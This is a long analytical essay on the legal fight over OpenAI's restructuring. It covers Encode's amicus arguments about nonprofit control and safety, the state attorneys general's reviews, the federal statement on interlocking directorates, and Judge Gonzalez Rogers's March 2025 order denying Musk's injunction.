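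The first half of this contains a serious safety argument. An AI developer that runs out of money falls behind, and a charity that controls such a company controls little that matters to the public. On this view, Encode risked making the charity's authority worthless by trying to protect it. Encode's best answer was a line from the Charter in which OpenAI says it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI, so the mission does not require OpenAI to be in front. That answer has limits, because a company can't do much to aid the leaders if it no longer understands what they are building.

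The second half of OpenAI's argument is less convincing on safety. Grants for health care and education may do much good, but they don't give anyone the power to hold back a dangerous system. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", and he wanted the original mission to govern product decisions, including safety measures.

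In October 2025 OpenAI completed its recapitalization and kept the feature that Encode most wanted to preserve, the nonprofit's control of the business. Taylor wrote that the deal gave OpenAI "the ability to keep pushing the frontier of AI". This outcome weakens the idea that OpenAI had to choose between capital and control, though investors might not have accepted the same terms in December 2024.

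### The stop-and-assist clause

Encode gave two examples of protections that would be weakened. The first comes from the Charter, in which OpenAI worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Encode did not quote the part where OpenAI says it would work out the specifics case by case and suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

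Encode asked how a for-profit company that has to seek a return for its investors could legally keep this promise to help a competitor. A public benefit corporation (PBC) probably could. Section 365(b) would protect an informed and disinterested board that sincerely thought the race had become too dangerous. But the directors would be giving up most of their company's value, and the stockholders who lost the money would be the ones entitled to sue. The restructuring would have left the promise legal but made OpenAI much less likely to keep it.

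The promise was weak to begin with. OpenAI decides whether another project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to AGI to count. Even a competitor that met every condition would have no contract to enforce. If the nonprofit's directors ignored the clause, they could tell an attorney general, perhaps sincerely, that their own project would serve humanity better.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle that Encode did not discuss. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Musk's side invoked in the same injunction motion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between two leading AI companies to stop competing might well draw a Section 1 claim, and a charity's control of one of them would not remove that risk.

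The clause was still useful to Encode as evidence that OpenAI once thought safety might require it to deliberately let a competitor get ahead. It would be unusual to ask that of a company with ordinary shareholders.

### The power to cancel equity

Encode's second example came from text messages that OpenAI had published two weeks earlier to embarrass Musk. In October 2022, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure was the only way OpenAI had seen to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He added that it "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode thought it obvious that the nonprofit's board could not do this after the restructuring.

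Encode's brief was very likely right that the board would be unable to simply cancel investors' equity after the restructuring. Under OpenAI's plan, investors would hold ordinary shares, and a board cannot simply cancel shares that investors have paid for. Fortune noted that under the old structure, investors would not profit from AGI because of how OpenAI would license it, and that the restructuring was likely to end this exception along with the limit on returns.

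It is harder to say how useful the power to cancel equity was. Encode's evidence for it was a text message that doesn't specify who decides that safety requires cancellation or what investors could do in response. They would almost certainly have sued. Canceling equity also doesn't switch off a model, but the threat of losing everything would give investors, and executives who held equity, less reason to press for a reckless release. A board might get most of that effect without ever using the power if people believed it would, though some may have doubted that after November 2023.

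### Putting the same promises in a PBC

Encode treated nonprofit control and the PBC form as alternatives, but a PBC's certificate of incorporation can include many provisions. It must name a public benefit, and OpenAI planned to use its existing mission. In principle, the company could also have copied the stop-and-assist clause into the certificate and issued shares that it could redeem in a defined emergency.

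Investors would have resisted the second of these. OpenAI wanted to raise capital "with conventional terms", and a share that disappears in an emergency is not conventional. A promise in a certificate can also be undone, because Delaware law generally lets a company's board and the holders of a majority of its voting shares amend the certificate. Investors who controlled the votes could eventually remove any provision that constrained them.

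The nonprofit could prevent that if it held a veto over amendments or the power to appoint the directors, but it would then be in control again. Encode's argument is therefore much stronger against a PBC that answers to investors than against the PBC form itself. In October 2025, OpenAI adopted a structure that places a nonprofit above a PBC. OpenAI now says its PBC is "required to advance its stated mission", which is more than section 365(a) alone requires.

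### Control that nobody may sell

Bret Taylor had answered Meta by promising the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., "full value" for its stake. In the last part of its brief, Encode argued that no such payment was possible, because the nonprofit's control of every company in the group was itself a charitable asset and was "priceless". OpenAI had warned investors that money might not play its usual role after AGI, and Altman had told *Wired* in 2023 that AGI was "going to get built exactly once". If both were true, Encode argued, no buyer could pay enough for the right to decide how AGI was built.

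Control is an asset. Buyers routinely pay more for a stake in a company if it comes with control. An attorney general who counted only the charity's expected profits would therefore undervalue what it owned.

Whether charity law lets anyone declare an asset unsaleable is much less clear, since a charity can ordinarily sell an asset for a fair price. A donor can sometimes forbid the sale of a particular gift, such as a painting or a piece of land, but OpenAI created the control over its business itself when it set up the for-profit in 2019, rather than receiving it as a gift. Encode cited no case in which a court had forbidden a sale because the asset was beyond price.

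Encode could have found a better basis in *Oberly*. In a passage that Encode did not quote, the court wrote that an action posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is *ultra vires*, meaning outside the charity's legal powers. That test doesn't depend on price. Suppose a charity exists to protect one species of bird and owns the only place where it nests. Even if a developer paid ten times the land's market value, the charity could not buy another nesting site, so the sale would defeat its purpose. If the birds also nested in five other places, the directors might reasonably sell one site and spend the proceeds protecting the rest.

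OpenAI's charity looks more like the second case than Encode allowed. Several companies were trying to build AGI, so controlling one of them would not give the charity control over how AGI arrives. Encode avoided this problem by "taking OpenAI at its word" that AGI would arrive once and transform everything. That is a fair way to embarrass a company that has made large claims to investors, but a judge deciding what the charity owned would want better evidence than interviews with OpenAI's chief executive.

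In its December post, OpenAI also said it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". If AGI comes gradually, in many versions and from several companies, then control at any one moment is not decisive. Encode cited the post but did not address this passage. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the new description because it made the old structure look less necessary, but the description may still be more accurate than the old one.

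Two months later, Musk bid $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. Taylor answered that OpenAI was "not for sale", Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The phrase would have fit in Encode's brief, but Taylor's board was still considering a plan under which the charity would take shares and a PBC would run the business.

Encode's objection was narrower than the word "priceless" suggests. It opposed a transfer of control to a for-profit "with no enforceable commitment to safety". That would not rule out a buyer with such a commitment, or a competitor that OpenAI chose to assist under the Charter, even though OpenAI would be giving up a great deal of influence. Public Citizen had wanted a high price for control, while Encode was in effect asking for binding safety obligations on whoever held it, which a regulator can write into an agreement.

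### What Hinton and Russell said

Encode's press release included statements from two computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, had received the Nobel Prize in Physics that autumn for his work on neural networks. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Both supported the brief publicly but did not write or sign it, and it does not include their statements. The release also named Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, but only as someone who had agreed to discuss the legal questions with journalists.

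Hinton said that OpenAI had made safety promises in its charter and had received "numerous tax and other benefits" as a nonprofit. He said that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a bad message to others in the field. His argument about keeping promises is closer to Meta's warning about copycat start-ups than to Encode's analysis of directors' duties. Gizmodo's headline overstated his position by saying he supported Musk's lawsuit. In the statement, he criticized the restructuring but said nothing about Musk's other claims. Gizmodo also cited his recent estimate to the BBC of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will lead to human extinction within thirty years.

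Russell came closer to the brief's third argument. He said the nonprofit's board was giving up "the ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk", and with it the board's reason for existing. He called it "abhorrent" that investors' profit-and-loss calculations alone should decide whether humanity survives. The word "alone" overstates the law, since a PBC's directors have to consider more than profit. But he identified Encode's main concern, which was whether anyone with a duty to the public could stop a release.

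Both men are authorities on whether advanced AI could be dangerous. They are informed outsiders on whether a Delaware PBC would handle the danger worse than a charity, which is mostly a question of law and management, and their views on it should be weighed accordingly. OpenAI's response in the press did not address either of them. Gizmodo and SiliconANGLE both reported its position that Musk lacked standing and wanted an advantage for xAI. Those objections concern Musk and don't obviously apply to a youth group or two professors.

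## Filings by Delaware, California and the federal government

State law made the Attorneys General of Delaware and California responsible for OpenAI's charitable assets, so unlike Encode, they did not have to persuade the judge that they could speak for the public. Both were looking into the restructuring by the time Encode filed.

### Delaware's review

Kathleen Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware, wrote to OpenAI after press reports that it might become a for-profit. She asked to review the terms of any such deal "prior to its consummation" and said that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in making sure that charitable assets did not pass into private hands "without due consideration". *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (Axios, 2024) made the letter public on October 30, 2024, a month before Musk asked for an injunction.

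Jennings then filed an amicus brief in Musk's case, telling the court that Delaware was investigating OpenAI's move from nonprofit to for-profit. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported the brief on January 2. She seems not to have asked Gonzalez Rogers to grant or refuse the injunction. According to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald, she said her office was responsible for ensuring that the conversion was in the public interest and determining whether the price was fair.

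Those two tests covered Meta's complaint about price and Encode's about control. An attorney general can consider both, so she can find the price fair and still oppose the deal. Control also affected the price. One person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the powers the nonprofit was going to give up could alone be worth billions of dollars.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) later said the original proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities. Encode had read the proposal the same way.

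Musk's side answered Jennings in early January, welcoming the investigation but arguing that Delaware had come too late, that its past conduct showed it had already failed as a regulator, and that it could not protect the plaintiffs' interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). In a filing from about the same time, his lawyers wrote that Delaware's handling of the matter "does not inspire confidence". Musk's camp had other reasons to distrust the state. A Delaware judge had rejected his $56 billion Tesla pay package in December, and his allies took Jennings's remarks as a rebuke and feared that she would rush the conversion through.

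The criticism about lateness is weak if it refers to the restructuring, because Jennings wrote to OpenAI in October and filed her brief within about a week of OpenAI publishing its plan on December 27. The criticism is stronger for the earlier years, since the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019 and Public Citizen's letters to both attorneys general had brought no visible result until the autumn of 2024.

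Musk was right that Jennings could not protect the plaintiffs' own interests. She acted for the charity's beneficiaries, while xAI wanted to raise money without interference and Musk wanted OpenAI to use his gifts as he had intended. But in request no. 3, he asked the judge to stop OpenAI, Inc. from giving up its assets. Jennings had authority over those assets and a better claim to say what should happen to them than Musk, who owned a competitor.

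Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff also wrote to both attorneys general, asking them to let outside investors bid for the nonprofit's stake and arguing that only an auction would get the charity the maximum value. A successful bidder could have gained control of OpenAI, and Musk made his own offer in February. His lawyers were telling the judge that Delaware could not be relied on while asking Delaware to help open the charity's stake to bidders. Someone can oppose a sale and still want an auction if the sale goes ahead, but taking both positions makes it harder to see Musk's objection to Jennings as purely a concern for the charity.

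### California's refusal to join

Musk's side named California Attorney General Rob Bonta as a defendant in November 2024, after he did not respond to their efforts to join him as a plaintiff. The federal rules permit this when someone who should be a plaintiff refuses to become one.

On January 31, 2025, Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) quotes his two grounds, the Eleventh Amendment and the plaintiffs' failure to state a claim against him. The Eleventh Amendment generally prevents private parties from suing a state in federal court without its consent, and this usually extends to suits against state officials in their official capacity. Continuing violations of federal law are an exception, but the charity claims arose under California law. On the second ground, a plaintiff has to allege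 that a defendant did something unlawful, and Musk's side had listed Bonta only because he had not replied.

The judge could accept either ground without deciding whether OpenAI was allowed to restructure, and Bonta seems to have offered no opinion on that. Staying out of the lawsuit also let him keep control of his own inquiry. If he had joined Musk as a plaintiff, he would have had to follow the schedule of a case that one of OpenAI's competitors was helping to run. His office had already given OpenAI until January 8 to answer its questions about the restructuring, according to The Markup's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company*.

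Musk and Zilis had separately applied to become relators, which would have let them sue on behalf of the people of California. In her March 4 order, Gonzalez Rogers noted that Bonta had not yet responded. His office refused the request on April 14 in a letter from Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, saying it did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. "It appears, however, that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use," Noble wrote, adding that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI sent the judge the letter the next day, attached to its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), ahead of a hearing listed for May 28.

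Musk's lawyer replied on April 15 that the office had misunderstood the $97.4 billion bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). In a court filing the same day, his lawyers wrote that the office appeared to "misapprehend" the complaint (Eslinger, *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*, 2025). They also told Gonzalez Rogers that the refusal was not final and that, if the office did not reconsider, they might ask a state court to review a decision that "prevents due representation of the People's interest" (MLex, *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice*, 2025). Noble declined, writing, "There is no statutory basis for reconsideration." OpenAI had submitted her letter to the court by June 11 (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over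 on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

Musk had a fairly good answer about the bid. If he won the lawsuit, the charity would keep its assets and he would have nothing to buy, so the bid made sense only if he lost. But he also had a personal stake in winning, because an order that delayed OpenAI's fundraising would help xAI. Noble's general point about relators therefore holds even if she misread the bid.

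Noble decided that Musk was the wrong person to sue on the public's behalf, but did not approve the restructuring. Tong noted that OpenAI still needed the office's approval. The refusal contradicts Meta, which had told Bonta in December that Musk and Zilis were well placed to represent Californians.

### The federal statement on shared directors

The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement of interest on January 10, 2025, four days before the date then set for the injunction hearing. The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) takes no position on the facts or on whether the judge should grant the motion. Most of its twelve pages concern section 8 of the Clayton Act, which forbids anyone to serve at the same time as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the overlap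 reduced competition, because Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for competitors to coordinate before anyone used it.

Musk's side complained about Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft until March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. OpenAI argued that there was nothing left to decide because neither still had a role on its board.

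The agencies argued that a resignation does not necessarily end a section 8 claim. If it always did, a company could stop when sued and start again afterwards, so a defendant has a "heavy burden" to show that the violation will not recur. They relied on *TRW v. FTC* (1981), in which a director had resigned, decided not to stand for re-election and sworn to avoid such positions in future. The Ninth Circuit still refused to treat the case as moot, that is, as no longer a live dispute. The agencies added that harm can continue after the overlap ends, because someone who learned a competitor's plans at a board meeting still knows them after leaving the board.

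The agencies also argued that an observer can count as a director in some circumstances. On their reading, a company that may not put its head of sales on another company's board can't avoid the law by sending her to the same meetings as an observer. They left the judge to decide the factual question of whether Microsoft had used Templeton's seat in this way.

The rest of the statement concerned California's unfair competition law and Musk's claim that OpenAI had organized an investor boycott of its competitors. On the boycott, the agencies wrote that an unspoken agreement can be enough, and that defendants cannot escape liability by showing that the victim found money elsewhere.

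Although formally neutral, the statement helped Musk on several disputed points of law. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) called the filing one "Supporting Elon Musk" and welcomed it after what he called the commission's "multi-year war against Elon Musk." But he objected to its argument about California law because the FTC had no direct interest in how a court interpreted a state statute.

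The agencies did not address safety and mentioned the risks of AGI only when they summarized Musk's complaint. Section 8 protects competition between companies, and companies can compete while taking dangerous risks. The statement therefore doesn't support the argument that nonprofit control protects the public, even though it favored Musk. Gonzalez Rogers later rejected the section 8 claim for lack of standing, because both overlaps had ended before the plaintiffs sued over them.

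### A reason to act or a reason to wait

Encode could argue that the restructuring was dangerous, while Delaware Attorney General Jennings could tell the judge that her office was already examining it and had the power to challenge it, which no private amicus could say of itself. California was also examining the restructuring, although Attorney General Bonta's motion asked for his removal from the case. The federal agencies disclosed no investigation of the restructuring.

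Jennings's news gave the judge some reason to wait. An injunction requires likely irreparable harm before trial, and OpenAI was less likely to close the deal suddenly while two regulators were asking about it. The Financial Times reported that a conversion was not imminent and would probably take months. An attorney general could also negotiate the terms of the restructuring, whereas Gonzalez Rogers, ruling on Musk's motion, could only freeze it or let it proceed. The Markup cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

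The attorneys general also did not need Musk's emails, because their authority came from OpenAI's status as a charity. If the judge denied Musk an injunction because his evidence was weak, both officials could still go to court on the public's behalf.

There was also an argument for acting, because a review doesn't stop a transaction. If OpenAI had closed the deal before Jennings finished, she would have had to sue, and a court would find it hard to reverse the deal once outside investors held the new shares. A freeze lasting only until the two reviews ended would have prevented that. It would have done OpenAI little harm if the reviews were going to take months anyway, though a longer freeze could have been expensive. Tong reported that, as of April, OpenAI had to complete the transition by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round.

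Neither attorney general is known to have asked for a freeze, which counts heavily against granting one. Jennings could easily have said in her brief that she needed time. On balance, her brief was a reason to wait, provided that she and Bonta were prepared to use their powers, but the judge could not check whether they were. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Delaware's brief or the federal statement in her March ruling, so it is unclear how much weight she gave them.

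In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let a revised restructuring go ahead. Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, said that they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Jennings had by then been reviewing the restructuring for more than a year, and Musk's side had at first called her late. In November, OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to "usurp" the two states' authority (Swift, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*, 2025). That argument was stronger after the regulators' decision than it would have been in January, when Jennings had only said that she was investigating, but it did not settle what OpenAI had promised Musk in return for his donations.

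## The March 2025 injunction ruling and what it took from the briefs

Gonzalez Rogers denied all four of Musk's injunction requests on March 4, 2025. In her sixteen-page order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she did not mention Encode, the Delaware Attorney General's brief or the federal agencies' statement of interest. She thought Musk's case on request no. 3, which Encode supported, could go either way, and she offered him an early trial because of the public interest in making a charity keep its promises. She made no finding on whether nonprofit control makes AI safer.

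### The hearing in February

The judge had heard the motion on February 4. According to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025), she began the three-hour hearing by telling Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, that an injunction was "extraordinary relief". She later objected that his proposed wording "would effectively have me running the business", and called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm in a dispute of "billionaires versus billionaires". Entrepreneur's *Musk v Altman Judge Says It Is a 'Stretch'* quotes her as adding, "It's not my job to somehow stop competition."

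Those remarks can't have encouraged anyone who wanted her to treat the case as a matter of public concern. But she was talking mostly about xAI, which had raised $11 billion and could hardly claim that OpenAI was depriving it of money. She thought the state-law claims, including the charitable trust claim, were probably plausible. *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) quotes her as saying, "It is plausible that what Mr. Musk is saying is true," and reports that she expected him to testify before a jury.

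Gonzalez Rogers also shared the federal agencies' concern about non-voting board observers. She said that Deannah Templeton, Microsoft's observer at OpenAI, "actually should not be there", because Templeton would have no reason to listen to the board if she reported nothing back.

None of these three accounts mentions any discussion of AI safety or the amicus briefs, though a passing reference might have gone unreported. The exchange that mattered most to the public-interest question was about tax. Musk's side first described a competitive harm. They said OpenAI had raised "publicly tax-subsidized money" to develop its technology and then moved the technology into for-profit companies, while its competitors did without the subsidy. The judge asked whether they meant that people shouldn't get a tax deduction for money that a nonprofit then converts to for-profit use, and they agreed. She had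 recast an injury to xAI as an injury to taxpayers, and she used that version in her order.

### How the judge decided request no. 3

Gonzalez Rogers first considered whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. California courts prefer to treat a gift as a trust rather than a conditional gift, which helped Musk a little, and some of his emails helped him more. In September 2017 he told OpenAI's founders to either "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" or do something on their own, and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

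The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of such a commitment and called the emails "highly suggestive". But no document set out terms for the gifts, and OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning the organization into a for-profit. She concluded that Musk's likelihood of success was a "toss-up".

She then wrote that the other three elements of the injunction test were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". If there was a trust, "preventing or remedying breach would be in the public interest". If there was a trust and OpenAI was breaching it, the balance of equities would "certainly" favor Musk, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit.

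Gonzalez Rogers cited the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale, which allows an injunction on "serious questions" if the balance of hardships tips sharply toward the applicant, but she did not explain why Musk failed that test. He probably could not use the other elements to make up for a weak showing on the merits because they all depended on the merits. A freeze would deprive OpenAI of nothing it was entitled to if it had promised to remain a nonprofit, but would otherwise hold up a lawful restructuring and put billions of dollars of investment at risk. With the chances about even, she could not say before trial that the hardships tipped sharply toward Musk.

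The judge denied the injunction but offered to try the charitable trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025. She cited "the public interest at stake" and the potential for harm from "a conversion contrary to law". The other claims would have to wait, and she thought the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

Both sides welcomed the ruling, and neither mentioned safety. As O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*, OpenAI said the case had "always been about competition". Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, was pleased with the offer of an early trial and looked forward to a jury finding that Altman had accepted charitable gifts knowing he had to use them for the public's benefit.

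### Searching the order for the outsiders

A word search of the order for the outsiders and their main subjects gives these results:

| Search term | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Encode | None |
| Amicus | One, in a quotation from a 1998 Supreme Court decision |
| Delaware | One, for OpenAI's certificate of incorporation there |
| Statement of interest | None |
| Attorney General | Several, all about California's |
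| Safety | None ("safe" appears only in "safe harbor") |
| AGI, or artificial general intelligence | None |

Judges often read briefs without citing them, so these results alone don't show that Gonzalez Rogers ignored the outsiders' briefs. A more informative test is whether she used anything she could only have taken from them.

The main legal materials in Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) were two Delaware decisions on charity directors' duties, the public benefit corporation statute and OpenAI's Charter. The judge used none of these. She and Encode both cited *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell*, but Encode cited it for a passage on the public interest, while she cited it for the sliding-scale test, as judges in the Ninth Circuit routinely do. To establish OpenAI's charitable purpose, she used the certificates of incorporation, which Musk had attached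 to his complaint. She then wrote that she took "plaintiffs' point" about the benefit to the public.

Gonzalez Rogers did at least answer the federal agencies' main argument. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* argued that ending a board overlap does not make a section 8 claim moot, and Musk's side made the same argument, also citing *TRW v. FTC*. She thought this confused mootness, which concerns whether a live claim has since lost its point, with standing, which concerns whether the plaintiff had a live claim to begin with. She wrote that "[t]here was no claim to moot" because both overlaps had ended before Musk's side sued over them.

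For this she relied on *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), in which the US government, as an amicus, argued that courts should presume future injury even where the defendant had stopped its conduct before the complaint was filed. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. The government in that case is the only amicus mentioned in her order. She attributed the similar argument in Musk's case to the plaintiffs, so she may not have had the agencies' version in mind. Because the claim failed on standing, she did not have to decide whether an observer counts as a director.

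She also did not cite Delaware's review of the restructuring as a reason to wait. Her offer of an early trial suggests she did not want to leave the matter entirely to the attorneys general, though she may simply have thought Musk's own claim deserved an answer before the deal closed.

The judge's reasoning on request no. 3 did not require a third party's help. The briefs may still have influenced her offer of an early trial, because Encode and Delaware had both told her that the restructuring affected people outside the case. But Musk's lawyers had told her the same thing, and she cited neither brief when she made the offer.

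### Charitable promises and safe AI

Encode wanted an injunction because it believed that a charity's control of OpenAI protected the public's interest in safe AI. Gonzalez Rogers accepted, conditionally, that the public has an interest in making charities keep their commitments. Either interest would have supported the injunction in this case, but the two lead to different results in others.

The judge's reasoning would apply in full to a museum charity that took millions of dollars from a donor on the understanding that it would remain a charity, then tried to become a company, even though nobody's safety depends on the museum. Encode's concern would be as strong as ever if an AI company that was a for-profit from the start, as most of OpenAI's competitors were, was about to release a dangerous system. But the judge's reasoning would not protect the public in that case, because the company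 never held charitable assets.

On irreparable harm, the judge's reasoning is closest to Meta's complaint about tax write-offs. Meta had not written to the court, so the resemblance probably reflects the plaintiffs' own argument at the hearing. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist whom Encode had named in its press release, thought this part of the order made little sense. In *Emergency pod*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded two days after the ruling, she said that only the Internal Revenue Service could really take a position on Musk's deduction. She added that OpenAI had probably saved little from its tax exemption, because the charity had hardly any income and the for-profit subsidiary would have to pay tax on its profits. If she is right, the taxpayers' loss was small compared with what was at stake in the restructuring, and Encode's concern about control better describes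 what the public might lose.

Two passages in the order come closer to addressing safety. In one, Gonzalez Rogers listed an April 2016 email from Musk among the evidence of what he had intended when he donated. Musk had called AI "a double-edged sword" in the email and wanted its power "widely distributed". She did not say whether she agreed. In the other, she accepted that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that the restructuring put at risk the aims of public benefit and open-source technology in OpenAI's certificates.

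The judge did not read a concern for safety into the certificates, though one could. Their reference to open source would complicate that reading. Many people who worry about catastrophic misuse also worry about open release of the most capable models, since the developer can't take them back. A court that held OpenAI strictly to the purpose in its certificates might protect an interest in wide access but somewhat reduce safety.

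Gonzalez Rogers had a good legal reason to leave the subject alone. An injunction protects against a legal wrong, and the wrong Musk alleged was a broken promise. The public interest can be a reason to grant or refuse an order that the claim supports, but it can't replace the claim. If OpenAI had made no enforceable promise, she could not have stopped the restructuring on the ground that it was dangerous.

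By tying the public interest to the promise, the judge also avoided deciding whether the public is safer if OpenAI wins the race to AGI or if it slows down, a question she was badly placed to answer. She would have faced it if she had weighed Encode's argument against the one Chan Loui expected from OpenAI, that the restructuring served its mission because there were "bad actors out there" and it needed capital to reach AGI before they did. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, pointed out that courts don't usually decide such questions, and the judge called the record before her in March 2025 "cursory".

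Even if the judge had agreed with Encode completely, the injunction would probably have failed. Encode's argument could have satisfied the public interest element unconditionally, because the public interest in safe AI did not depend on Musk's emails. But Musk would still have had only an even chance on the merits, and the balance of hardships would still have depended on what OpenAI had promised him.

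### Was the order a signal?

Several commentators thought the ruling was worse for OpenAI than the headlines suggested. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that the judge "went out of her way to signal" that the restructuring might violate OpenAI's charitable purpose. He thought the main doubt was whether Musk had standing, and that if Musk clearly did, "the injunction would be justified". An unnamed former OpenAI employee told Lovely that Musk's chances would then be "definitely over 75%". Chan Loui also saw standing as the main obstacle. She called it "a very plausible reading" that the judge had written the order to get the attorneys general to act.

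Footnote 11 contradicts the part about standing. OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue because he no longer had any role there. Gonzalez Rogers compared two editions of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law. The older edition generally doesn't let a settlor (the person who creates a trust) sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the newer one does. She followed the newer edition, found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" for purposes of the motion, and denied OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim on that ground. She did deny requests no. 2 and no. 4 for lack of standing, which may explain the confusion.

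In fairness to Lovely and Chan Loui, the question of standing overlaps with the question of whether a trust existed. Musk can only be the settlor of a trust if there is one, so if his gifts created no trust, he would also lose the basis of his standing. But the judge treated the existence of a trust as a question about the merits. The case lacked proof of a promise to Musk, so an attorney general who relied on that promise would have faced the same toss-up. If standing had been the only thing missing, an attorney general, who has it by law, could have stepped into a case that was nearly won.

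An attorney general would not need to rely on what Musk expected when he donated. Chan Loui said that, regardless of those expectations, OpenAI's assets were charitable because of its commitment to the public. Lovely also quoted Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA. Dorff said a charity may change its purpose only when the old one is defunct, as when the March of Dimes moved on from polio after the disease had been nearly eradicated. He also said that giving up control of OpenAI, "even for a lot of money, is not equivalent" to keeping it. These arguments are serious and resemble Encode's, but the order contains neither of them because Musk's claim did not require the judge to decide what OpenAI owed the public apart from what it owed him.

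The order does not emphasize the standing of either state's attorney general, although Lovely also wrote that the judge had "repeatedly emphasized" it. The order does not mention Delaware's attorney general, and it mentions California's only as a defendant, in a quotation from the self-dealing statute, and in connection with Musk's unanswered request to sue on the state's behalf. The judge did not invite either attorney general to act.

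On a narrower reading, the public-interest passages only apply the last element of the injunction test to Musk's claim. Most of the wording supports this reading, since the judge repeatedly said that her conclusions held only if a trust had been created. The former employee argued that judges usually decide on the narrowest ground and discuss more only "with purpose". But under the sliding scale, which weighs the elements of the test against each other, the judge had an ordinary reason to go on to the public interest after calling the existence of a trust a toss-up.

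The narrower reading explains less well why the judge offered an early trial, which Dorff called "highly unusual". She could have denied the motion and let the case proceed on the normal schedule. On the first page, she described the core claims as "allegedly more urgent in terms of public, not private, considerations", and her sentence about the public's money has no "if" in it. She evidently thought a conversion could do real harm to people other than Musk. But she was careful to write "allegedly" on the first page and "contrary to law" on the last, so it goes too far to say that she considered the restructuring unlawful.

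Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, gave the most accurate summary of the ruling, in Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction*. He understood the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. Dorff called the ruling "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to move quickly. That was true whatever the judge thought of the merits, so the ruling could cause OpenAI trouble without being a signal to anyone.

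Chan Loui also noted that if an attorney general fails to act, for example for lack of staff, a court can sometimes let a party with a special interest sue to protect a charity. The court would consider whether the charity's assets would otherwise go unprotected, how serious the alleged misconduct was, and whether the relief sought suited the charity's purposes. With that status, an organization concerned with AI safety could have argued about OpenAI's duties to the public as a party, with the right to demand documents and question witnesses. Gonzalez Rogers did not raise this option in her order, and it would have been hard to justify because two attorneys general were already reviewing the restructuring.

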